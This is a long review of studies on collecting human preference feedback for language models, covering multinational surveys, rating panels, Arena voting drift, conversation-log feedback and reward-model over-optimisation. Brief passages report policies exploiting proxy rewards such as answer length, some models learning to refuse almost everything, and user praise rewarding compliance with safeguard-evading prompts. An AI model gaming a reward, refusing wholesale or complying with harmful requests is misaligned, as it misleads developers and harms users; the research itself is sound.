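In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study led by researchers at Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for a fault in the answers that people rate. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a funny wedding toast, and picked one of four answers to each. Participants used the main local language, except in India, where they used Hindi or English.

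The researchers had chosen three of the answers to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values. The fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Most of the scales came from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour individual autonomy and tolerance.

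Each participant's position on a scale was the average of their choices. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales. In all five countries, people were spread over every combination of values. In English, nearly all the models' scores combined secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models.

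The scores don't show that the models' answers suit only 41% of people, because they leave out every occasion on which a participant chose Llama's default answer. Participants did so 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, whereas picking at random among four answers would give 25%. With those choices left out, a typical American's position on the two scales is based on only five or six choices in total, while each model's score is an average over all the relevant prompts. Averages of a few choices vary more by chance, so the scores exaggerate how much more people differ from one another than models do. But chance doesn't explain why the models all lean the same way while people's scores centre on the middle.

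The disagreement was within countries, which is the most important result for feedback from many countries. The distributions of scores in the five countries looked much alike. Inglehart and Welzel devised their scales to explain differences between countries on questions such as the importance of God or the morality of abortion. Zhang and colleagues found that the scales did not separate the countries on everyday prompts. For these prompts, a user's country poorly predicts the answer she wants, and a separate reward model for each country would average away most of the disagreement. Countries may differ more on religion or politics, which the everyday prompts largely avoided.

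A difference between users' ratings in two languages can also come from the model. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. Indians who use the same product in Hindi and in English may therefore be rating different answers, so their ratings may differ even if they want the same thing.

### Why more votes on similar answers would not help

To get answers for people to compare, developers usually sample a model several times independently. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four such answers included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time, averaged over the models. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choice is, did not reliably increase these figures, because a model can vary its words without varying the values they express.

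Suppose a user writes that she is struggling with a loss, and that people judge the answers by their warmth and their religious content. A simple reward would be:

reward = a × warmth + b × religious content

Some users have a positive b because they want religious consolation, and others have a negative b. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards:

difference = a × (difference in warmth) + b × (difference in religious content)

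If both answers are secular, the second term is zero whatever the value of *b*, so believers and non-believers who care equally about warmth vote the same way. With a million votes, the developer could estimate *a* very precisely and still learn nothing about *b*. It might even conclude that users agree, because none of the choices it offered could show their disagreement.

When only a few sets include a religious answer, collecting more votes helps slowly. If 15% of sets include one, a thousand sets give voters 150 chances to express that preference. A method that raises the rate to 60% gives them 600, so a developer using the first method would need four times as many sets to match it. If the model never gives a religious answer to a prompt, more votes on that prompt can't reveal the preference.

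This problem is likely to be severe in a deployed product that asks users to compare two samples from the same model. PRISM participants made this kind of comparison after their opening message, and Kirk and colleagues report that the two answers were more alike and received closer ratings than answers from different models. Adding more users in more countries would not solve the problem, because they would also be choosing between similar answers.

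### Making the candidates differ

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling as a remedy: once a set contains one kind of answer, another of that kind is less likely. They ask one model to write four answers together, using the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in context, so it can avoid repeating them. Although the instruction doesn't name specific values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

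To find out whether this helps training, the researchers built three versions of a dataset from PRISM's opening prompts. In the first, Llama 3.3 70B wrote each answer independently. The second used PRISM's original answers from 21 models. In the third, Llama wrote varied answers together. GPT-4o then labelled all three versions as a person who always prefers one kind of value would. The researchers trained models on these labels and had GPT-4o judge whether their answers expressed that value more than the original model's did. The table gives the win rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after imitation training followed by DPO. A rate of 50% means training made no difference.

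| Preferred value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Asking one model for variety was thus more useful than sampling 21 models independently. The labels came from a single judge with a fixed preference, so disagreement among voters can't explain the failures in the first two columns. The same judge scored the result. This makes it a fair test of whether training can pick up the judge's preference, but it doesn't show whether people with traditional values would like the trained model better.

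The gains were not universal. When the researchers put ten examples in the smaller model's prompt instead of training it, varied answers did not move it towards survival values, and it did worse with them (43%) than with answers from 21 models (49%). One reinforcement learning method often needed a stronger KL penalty with the independently sampled answers, because under a weaker one some models learned to reply "no" to almost everything. This comparison is therefore less controlled than the one for DPO, where the penalty was nearly always the same. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weaker for the remedy than for the problem, since they measured only two scales of values.

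Asking a model for diverse answers has a drawback in a continuous feedback loop. The model writes answers it would not normally give, so votes on them provide more information about people's values and less about the mistakes users currently encounter. The Community Alignment dataset includes three varied answers and one default answer in the first turn of each conversation.

### Who gets into an international panel

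Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The typical participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, which lets a developer separate disagreement about an answer from differences in what people ask.

A data-labelling company hired and paid the participants, but it struggled to match each country's users of generative AI. Of the Indian participants, 69% were men and 74% were under 35. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the labelling software. Education was the hardest characteristic to balance. About 82% of the Indian participants and 74% of the Brazilians had completed post-secondary education. The researchers later selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but about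 74% of the Indian subset were still graduates.

Part of the reason is that every participant needed some English. The instructions were in English, and people who judged answers in Hindi or Portuguese had to explain their choices in English so the company's staff could check them. PRISM was almost entirely in English. A panel can therefore cover many countries and still miss most of the people in them who would use a model only in their own language. The YouGov survey, which used local languages, is the exception among these studies, but its participants judged answers to prompts the researchers picked.

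Panels may differ from users even where language is no barrier. Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site now called Arena, and found that OpenAI's GPT models did much worse in PRISM than on the site, while Zephyr 7B did much better. The two groups were different people, but visitors to the site also asked more about programming and practical tasks, and Prolific paid its participants. The comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

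### OpenAI's comparison with its written rules

OpenAI used a panel to revise the Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked answers to prompts on which views were likely to differ (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025). Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, OpenAI supplied three answers written to cover different opinions and one from GPT-4o.

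OpenAI asked its model GPT-5 Thinking to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not read, and compared its rankings with theirs. On average, the two agreed about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

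The 80% figure depends partly on the model that did the ranking, and a different model could produce a different figure from the same rules and participants. OpenAI admits that the Spec leaves much open to interpretation, and that the model's training on human preferences probably influenced its reading. The model may therefore have agreed with people on points that the written rules don't settle.

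OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreement into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model drafted amendments and kept those that brought the ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' rankings and explanations and drafted amendments by hand. The researcher recognised from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But no researcher could read the explanations of a much larger panel this way.

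After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. LLMBase's news summary, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), lists guidelines on political content among the changes. OpenAI was less willing to alter rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy. It also wanted more deliberation before far-reaching changes, because people who rank single answers don't have to consider, for example, whether a permissive rule would allow targeted political persuasion on a large scale. This is a reasonable objection to treating votes as policy, but it also means that OpenAI decided which preferences counted. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

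Participants could write their explanations in their native language but had to be able to read English, which OpenAI lists as a source of selection bias. In Japan or Mexico, people who read English well may be more educated and more familiar with American products than others in their country, which could raise agreement with rules written by an American company. Nobody measured the size or direction of this effect. OpenAI also focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement to later work, so the exercise helps check a single set of default rules but reveals little about regional differences.

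### What users say in interviews

Interviews avoid the problem of similar answers because people can describe something no model offered them. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its chatbot Claude to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on 80,508 interviews in 70 languages with people from 159 countries. Claude also sorted people's answers into categories.

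Some hopes and worries varied by region. Learning was the main hope of 14% of respondents in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide. Surveillance and privacy worried 17% of respondents in Western Europe and 7% in East Asia. The similarities between regions were greater than the differences. Unreliability, jobs and loss of human control were the leading concerns almost everywhere, and at least 60% of respondents in every country viewed AI positively. Across all regions, 12% of respondents worried that AI is too restricted and 11% that it is too agreeable. These complaints call for different changes to a model's behaviour, and a regional average would hide both.

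All respondents were existing users who had volunteered. About 23,000 came from North America and about 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) confirms that people in high-income countries use Claude more intensely. The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears, which Anthropic acknowledges may have led people to focus on the positive.

Even with a perfect sample, developers couldn't tell from such interviews alone which answers a model should be trained to give. Anthropic says that the findings help shape how it builds Claude, but a wish for more time with one's family doesn't show which of two answers to a question about email is better. PRISM found a weak correlation between stated and observed preferences, which is another reason not to infer one from the other. Interviews are more useful for finding subjects that a set of prompts has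 missed, which developers can then test with real choices.

### Asking the same question again

To detect changing preferences, researchers have to ask comparable samples the same question at different times. Global Dialogues, a survey series by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, comes closest to this in some respects. Every other month, the project asks a sample meant to represent the world about a new set of topics. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In a round on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, nearly half the respondents wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, according to the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*.

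The project covers a new topic in each round, so answers on those topics cannot show a trend. It has also promised results across all rounds for a set of questions about trust, and these could show change. With about 1,000 people per round, the difference between two rounds would have to exceed about 4 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, even under ideal sampling. For a region with 150 respondents, it would have to exceed about 11 points. A change in trust also need not affect which answer people prefer.

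Other repeated surveys have different weaknesses. The polling company Ipsos has surveyed attitudes to AI every year since 2022, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out that the set of participating countries has changed, so the global average can move even if opinion within each country stays the same. Comparing only the countries included every year would remove that problem. In April, Anthropic (2026) launched a monthly survey of Claude users about their work and the economy. Its results could change just because new people start using Claude.

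A question's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* describes AI as a varied and shifting concept, and a person asked in 2022 and again in 2026 whether she trusts AI would probably have different products in mind each time. A stored prompt with a fixed set of answers avoids this problem.

None of these studies has yet measured preferences twice with comparable samples. PRISM and the YouGov survey each took place once. Community Alignment collected data in two waves, in spring and autumn 2025, but used the second to recruit groups that the first had missed, so a difference between the waves could come from the change in participants. The YouGov survey would be the easiest to repeat, since Zhang and colleagues published all 60 prompts with their answers. With 3,000 people in each country and about 1,000 seeing each prompt, a second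 survey could detect a change of about 4 percentage points in the share choosing a given answer.

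## Public voting sites and conversation logs

Public voting sites collect judgements every day, so their records can show changes that a one-off survey can't. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used votes from Arena to investigate the common complaint that AI models get worse after release.

Users' complaints that a model has gotten worse are sometimes justified, because a company can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of the model behind ChatGPT and found that they behaved differently on several tasks. But users may also complain because they have come to expect more. To tell these causes apart, researchers need people to judge an unchanged model repeatedly without knowing which model it is.

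### Verdicts on unchanged models

Visitors to Arena can choose one of two answers, declare a tie or vote that "both are bad". The site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote. Chen and colleagues started with 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept the 1,260,967 in which both models were fixed versions. These were either dated releases that companies publish as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, or open models with fixed weights. The researchers left out names such as gemini-pro, which can refer to different models at different times.

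For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. The share also rose in all fourteen pairs that visitors had judged at least 50 times in each of two periods, from 15.5% overall in May to October 2023 to 23.3% in February to August 2024.

The site's overall figures hid the change because better answers almost offset harsher voting. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though an average model from the later month would be expected to score 78% against an average model from the earlier month.

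### Why the rise is standard drift

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a threshold model. The voter perceives each answer as having some quality, and she has a threshold, the lowest quality she will accept. Leaving out ties, the rule is:

if the better answer's quality is below the threshold, vote "both are bad"; otherwise, vote for the better answer

Suppose a voter rates two answers 6 and 5 out of 10. With a threshold of 5 for an acceptable answer, she votes for the first, and with a threshold of 7 she rejects both. She prefers the first answer in either case, so only her standard has changed.

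In 2024, the share of votes won by the model with the higher overall rating on the site, among votes that picked a winner, showed no trend. The margin of error allows for a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction over seven months, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The higher-rated model's share would probably have changed if voters' preferences had drifted towards different models. The ranking was less stable in 2023, when this share fell by up to 9.4 points during the first months. Few people were voting then, and the site had only a small set of early models.

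A stable ranking of models is evidence against a large, general shift in which models people prefer. People could still have changed their minds about particular kinds of answer without changing the overall results, and the records contain no prompts or answers that would reveal such changes.

"Both are bad" votes could also rise if people asked harder questions, companies ran the models differently or the site changed its design. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility and still found a rise. It was 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, and 1.16 among models whose answers stayed about the same length, a sign that the company hadn't changed how it ran them. Within the periods between changes to the site's voting page, it was between 1.03 and 2.61, depending on which changes they counted. The researchers could adjust only for prompt features the site had recorded, so an unrecorded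 change in what people asked might still explain part of the rise.

Changes in who voted can't explain all of the rise in "both are bad" votes, because the same voters became harsher. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points a month. Among voters who judged the same pair more than a month apart, it was 2.30 points a month, although this estimate rests on only 11,642 votes. Newcomers were also harsher than earlier newcomers. Their first vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived.

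Newcomers may have higher standards because they have used other AI products. Chen and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, in which progress across all AI products raises expectations of each one. Voters did not judge more harshly after seeing a strong model in the previous comparison, so any such effect probably builds up gradually. But the models on the site improved almost linearly over time, so the data can't separate the effect of that improvement from that of anything else that grew over the same months. The votes also don't show whether people raised their standards or got better at spotting faults.

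The rise appeared in all seven of the most common languages, ranging from about 1.5 points a month in English and Japanese to 3.75 in Korean. The Korean estimate has a wide margin of error, but even its lower end is above the English figure. A company with users in many countries therefore shouldn't assume that all its users' standards rise at the same speed.

The voter identifiers come from network addresses, so members of a household may share one, and one person may have several. Some apparent changes in a single voter may therefore be differences between people. The voters were also volunteers with an interest in comparing models. About 92% of the votes date from 2024, and half of them concerned pairs that the site had tested for about two months or less, so the long trend is pieced together from many short ones. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards have kept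 rising since.

### Thumbs, votes and frozen references

Whether a user gives a thumbs-up depends on their standards, so developers who combine old and new ratings can rank answers wrongly. Suppose an early version of a chatbot gave short answers, and 80% of its ratings were thumbs-up. A year later, users have become stricter and would approve of only 65% of those answers, while the new version's fuller answers get 72%. Users who saw both would choose the fuller answers, but a model trained on all the ratings would learn that short answers are better because their recorded approval was higher.

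Votes for one answer over another avoid this error, but they don't show the change in standards, and they become scarcer as standards rise. Chen and colleagues recommend asking which answer in each pair is better and whether each answer is acceptable.

They also propose keeping some unchanged models among those being judged, as references. If verdicts on these models become harsher, the developer can subtract the change from the verdicts on other models. To test the idea, Chen and colleagues took 18 frequently judged models. For each one, they estimated the monthly changes in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include it, and subtracted them from the votes on its own pairs. The average trend in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse. Afterwards, three did, and one seemed to be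 getting better.

A company could do the same with its own chatbot. If users reject 15% of its answers in spring and 22% in autumn, while their rejections of a frozen model's answers rise from 10% to 15%, then about 5 of the 7 points probably come from users becoming stricter. The company would still have to explain the other 2. The subtraction assumes that standards rise equally for both models, and given the differences between languages, it is probably best done separately for each region.

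With frozen references, some users must receive answers from an outdated model. The questions also vary, because users keep asking new ones. Stored prompts with stored answers would keep them constant, but a panel would have to judge them outside ordinary use. A developer shouldn't always remove the drift. If people now need better answers, the uncorrected rejection rate accurately measures their dissatisfaction, so Chen and colleagues advise reporting both the corrected and uncorrected rates.

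### A national voting site

Arena's votes come mainly from English speakers. To collect more votes in French, France's Ministry of Culture and its digital affairs directorate opened compar:IA in October 2024. Visitors compare two unnamed models, then see the models' names and an estimate of the energy used (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). The site aims to teach the public about language models and to publish prompts and votes that others can use to train and test models.

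By 7 February 2026, compar:IA had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. About 89% of its data was in French, compared with about 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. A national collection therefore gives small companies and researchers material they would otherwise struggle to obtain. Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues point out in *The future of open human feedback* that leading AI companies collect most human feedback and keep it private. Even compar:IA's data is only partly open for training, because the terms of proprietary models and some open ones allow others to analyse their answers but not to train on them.

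Taking part is easy because visitors need no account and can start as soon as they tick a box to consent to reuse of their data. But the site doesn't record anyone's age, education, profession or location, so nobody can reweight the votes to match the French population or tell whether a French speaker lives in Lyon, Montreal or Dakar. The site also identifies visitors only for a short session, so researchers can't repeat Chen and colleagues' test of whether the same voter becomes harsher over time.

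The missing information will matter more as the site grows. Pix, a national platform for digital skills, has added compar:IA to its course on AI, and Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026. If the votes then change, researchers could not tell from the records whether the students had caused the change or earlier users had come to want something different. With frozen references, they could at least check whether verdicts on old models had shifted, provided the site ran those models the same way throughout. The site has changed its policy on system prompts before, and some of the companies that host its models may use compressed versions without saying so.

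A national site can also reach many people but collect little from some industries. Science, technology and education account for nearly a third of compar:IA's topics. Because the site may publish any conversation, people are reluctant to enter confidential work, and questions from law, healthcare and company administration are scarce. Termignon and colleagues suggest separate sites with restricted access for such fields.

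FeeL, short for Feedback Loop, is a much smaller project that set out to retrain a multilingual model on its users' feedback. Users could chat with the model in their own language and rewrite answers that sounded unnatural. According to its announcement, this feedback would improve the model "in real time". FeeL's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists about 1,220 rows of feedback, last updated in July 2025, and an app that shows an error. The only model on the page dates from December 2024, and the page includes no test of whether feedback improved it.

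### Feedback in users' replies

Users often judge an answer without pressing a rating button, for example by writing "that's wrong" or repeating the question in other words. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found 101 cases of such feedback in 77 of 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Users rephrased a request 37 times, pointed out an error 31 times, asked for clarification 24 times and praised an answer only 9 times. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users correct a model more often than they thank it because correcting it is more likely to get them what they want.

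Estimates of how common this feedback is depend heavily on the definition. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, counted requests for missing detail as feedback. They labelled every user message after the first in about a hundred conversations and found feedback in more than half of these messages. *WildReward* (2026) treated a message as neutral unless the user explicitly expressed a judgement, and classed about 82% of 10,000 follow-up messages as neutral and 17% as negative. All of its messages, and some of Liu and colleagues', came from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share them.

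Automatic methods of finding feedback make many mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested their method on conversations they had labelled by hand. It flagged 134 passages, but only 58 matched the human labels, so it missed 43 of the 101 real cases. It gave the right category to only 38 of the 58. Applied to 334,319 longer conversations, the method produced 173,859 examples. If it was equally accurate there, nearly 100,000 of those examples would not match human labels.

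Some of these errors are debatable. After a model had explained how it worked, one user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The method classified this as a request for clarification, while the human reader considered it a new question. Liu and colleagues used a different model and set of conversations, and did better on one measure but worse on another. About 61% of the messages they flagged contained feedback, but they flagged only 36% of all the messages that contained it. With those error rates, a developer would flag 29% of messages if 50% contained feedback.

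Feedback can mislead developers even when it is extracted correctly. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised the model for answering inappropriate requests. *WildReward* reports that users also complained after a model had correctly refused. Praise tended to follow well-written prompts in WildChat but poor ones in LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of them attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A developer who rewarded praised responses from both datasets would therefore reinforce harmful compliance along with good work. Training experiments have accordingly produced mixed results.

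### What model judges miss

Developers might not need users' complaints if another model could find the same faults by reading the answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested this by planting errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions. One kind of error removed an essential detail. For example, without the condition limiting it to inactive accounts, a database command would delete every account. A small model (Qwen3-8B) and a larger one (Gemini 3 Flash) then tried to improve the answers, with and without a simulated user's complaint. The researchers repeated the test with complaints from real conversations.

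| Type of fault | Model revising the answer | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Small | 43% | 78% |
| Planted error | Large | 86% | 96% |
| Real complaint | Small | 26% | 53% |
| Real complaint | Large | 70% | 89% |

The complaints helped both models, especially the small one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases where only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the fault, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. With real complaints, it chose the corrected answer in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the small one. With planted errors, it did so in 55% and 81% of cases. The remaining cases include ties as well as choices of the faulty answer. A developer who relied on such a judge could wrongly conclude that the feedback had not helped.

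The planted errors provide the stronger evidence, because the researchers knew what was wrong. For real complaints, a model judged whether each revision had fixed the fault, and its judgments agreed poorly with a human's. Agreement was 0.24 for real complaints and 0.81 for planted errors, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A model given a complaint is also more likely to respond to it, whether or not the complaint is right.

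Before the test with real complaints, the researchers removed those that applied only to the person who made them. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that is useful for answering her, but the model shouldn't make everyone's pasta recipes vegan. A model classified only 48% of the complaints as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. Much of the feedback in logs may therefore be better suited to personalisation than to retraining a shared model.

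### Who gets heard

Users rarely press feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat tool for software developers for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 0.6% of roughly 36,000 turns, and about 2% of conversations contained a rating. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of Claude's answers, cautions that users may be more likely to rate very good and very bad conversations than ordinary ones.

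Two regions that are equally satisfied with a model can have different approval rates if their users differ in how often they rate answers. Suppose users in both regions are satisfied with 80% of answers and give a thumbs-up to 0.3% of those. In region A they give a thumbs-down to 1.5% of unsatisfactory answers, and in region B, where people complain less, to 0.5%. Out of 100,000 answers in each region, A produces 240 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 44%. B produces 240 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, a rate of 71%. The developer would wrongly conclude that the model works much better in B, and collecting more ratings would increase confidence in that conclusion.

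The design of feedback buttons affects which problems users report. Some products that Frik and colleagues inspected hid the buttons until the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it. In their test of a new tool, some people asked to report a serious problem ignored the thumbs buttons at first and looked for another way to report it, because they thought the thumbs were just for voting. Some products offered lists of complaints with terms such as "overactive refusal", which few users would recognise. In 2023, according to *Constraining Participation* (2024), the checkboxes in ChatGPT's feedback window followed a framework common among AI developers, that answers should be helpful, honest and harmless. A user complaining that the model had used the wrong form of address for her country would have had to explain this in the text box.

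Users may also not know what they are agreeing to. Most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined did not explain how the company would use feedback or what data the product would send with the feedback. Some showed a privacy notice only after they had sent the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the data analysed in *Who's in Charge?*, a rating came with the earlier part of the conversation, and Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones. Users who know this may avoid rating answers about their health or their job.

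Privacy protection can change whose feedback remains. Before publishing data, compar:IA uses a language model to look for personal details in each conversation, and removes the whole conversation if the model finds any. This excludes about 5% of conversations, probably including a larger share of those about health or family problems than of those about school science.

Regional differences in consent could have a much larger effect. Suppose two regions have equal numbers of users and conversations. In region A, the company may train on conversations unless the user objects, and 80% remain available. In region B, it needs permission, and 10% of users give it. Region A then supplies 89% of the training data. Counting each conversation from region B eight times as much would balance the regions, but the data would still lack the views of the 90% of users in region B who gave no permission.

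## Controlled experiments on fresh preference data and users' replies

A reward model can become stale through policy shift, in which the language model's answers move away from those that people judged. This is the only cause of staleness that researchers can study without waiting for anyone's views to change. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the resulting damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

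### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring the effect with people would have taken too many labels, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model play the part of people. The score it gave an answer counted as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models, called proxies, like the one a developer would have. They then trained a policy to raise a proxy's score and checked the true reward along the way. The proxy's score kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the results:

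true reward = d × (α − β × log d), where d = √KL

Here d is the policy's distance from its starting model, which has a true reward of zero. The number α is the true reward at a distance of 1, and β sets how quickly further movement stops increasing the true reward. The true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. It returns to zero when d is 7.4 and is negative after that, but a developer who watched only the proxy's score would see no reason to stop training.

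Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall to two kinds of error. The first is random, so some of the proxy's highest-scoring answers scored well only by chance. Random error makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy's score, but doesn't make the true reward fall. The true reward falls mainly because the proxy relies on patterns that hold among the judged answers but not beyond them. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers beyond what readers want.

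Larger proxies and more labels both led to higher true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of the number of labels, so a developer can't use their results to calculate how many new votes it needs.

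The KL penalty did little to help. It had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments of the answers in place of the true reward. Correcting for length in training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

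### What repeated rounds should add

Developers already had a remedy. Gao and colleagues credit Yuntao Bai and colleagues' work of 2022 for the practice of periodically collecting new human feedback and training a new reward model on it. Meta also collected feedback in stages for Llama 2 in 2023. The formula gives an estimate of what this should achieve. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round covers d/k, and the rounds add up to:

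true reward = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

The gain over a single round is β × d × log k. With α at 1, β at 0.5 and a total distance of 7.4, one round leaves the policy no better than it started. Two rounds bring the true reward to 2.6, four to 5.1 and eight to 7.7. Each doubling adds the same amount, so the eighth round adds much less than the second. Repeated rounds don't reduce the random errors, because these affect every new reward model in the same way.

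Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. It assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and the researchers expect it to fail when rounds become very short. In practice, each new reward model would need enough new labels to be as accurate as the last. A separate reward model for a region supplying 500 comparisons a round might do little better than guessing if it resembled the models in this experiment.

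The simulated judge's preferences also stayed fixed. The experiment therefore isolates policy shift well, but it provides no evidence about adapting to people whose views change.

### Offline and online training from the same labels

A new round of feedback gives the developer both answers from the current policy and new labels on them. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested the value of new answers without any new labels from the original judge. Like Gao and colleagues, these Google DeepMind researchers used a large model as the judge and treated its verdicts as true. The judge labelled one set of stored pairs, and both the online and offline methods started from those labels.

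In offline training, the policy learned directly from the stored pairs, using a method similar to DPO. In online training, a second model first learned to predict the judge's labels. The policy then wrote two new answers to a prompt, the second model picked one, and the policy trained on the resulting pair. The updated policy wrote the next two answers, and so on. Apart from where the answers came from, the two methods trained the policy in the same way.

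With both methods, quality rose and then fell on all four datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena. Online training generally gave better answers at the same distance from the starting model, and its peak was higher on every dataset. This is surprising because the second model had learned only from the same stored labels. It also got worse at predicting the judge's choices as the policy moved away from the stored answers, which helps explain why quality eventually fell under online training too.

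Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap:

- **Variety.** Online training might win because it covers more kinds of answer. The researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This hardly helped, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it closed most of the gap. A little shuffling did no harm, so the answers need only be roughly current.
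- **Quality.** The stored answers might simply be too poor. But when the researchers replaced them with answers from a fully trained online policy, offline training barely improved on the starting model.
- **Skill at ranking.** Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly and online policies fewer than half, yet the online policies wrote better answers.
- **Method and size.** The gap remained with a different type of training loss and with larger policies.

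Offline training improved when the stored answers resembled those the starting model would write. A small example shows why this could matter. Suppose a policy gives a good answer and a bad answer 10% of the time each, and training reduces these to 5% and 1%. Training on the pair rewards this change because the good answer is now five times as likely as the bad one. But the policy now writes something else 94% of the time, up from 80%, and the stored data don't show how good those other answers are. Online training would soon sample some of them and have the second model compare them. In the experiments, the stored winning answers also became less likely during training, most clearly under the offline method.

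These results provide some of the documentation on on-policy data that Lambert found lacking. However, the policies in most tests had only 770 million parameters, and the researchers did not account for the extra computing that online training requires. The researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

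### New answers are not new judgements

The online method used no new verdicts from the original judge, so its success doesn't show that a developer needs continuous feedback from people. The table separates the two factors.

| Procedure | Answers | Judgements | What it can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline training on stored pairs | Old | Old | Neither the policy's changes nor people's |
| Online training with a frozen AI judge | New | Predicted from old labels | Changes in the policy, while the judge stays accurate |
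| A panel judging stored answers again | Old | New | Changes in people's views |
| Repeated rounds with new human labels | New | New | Both, though not which one caused a change |

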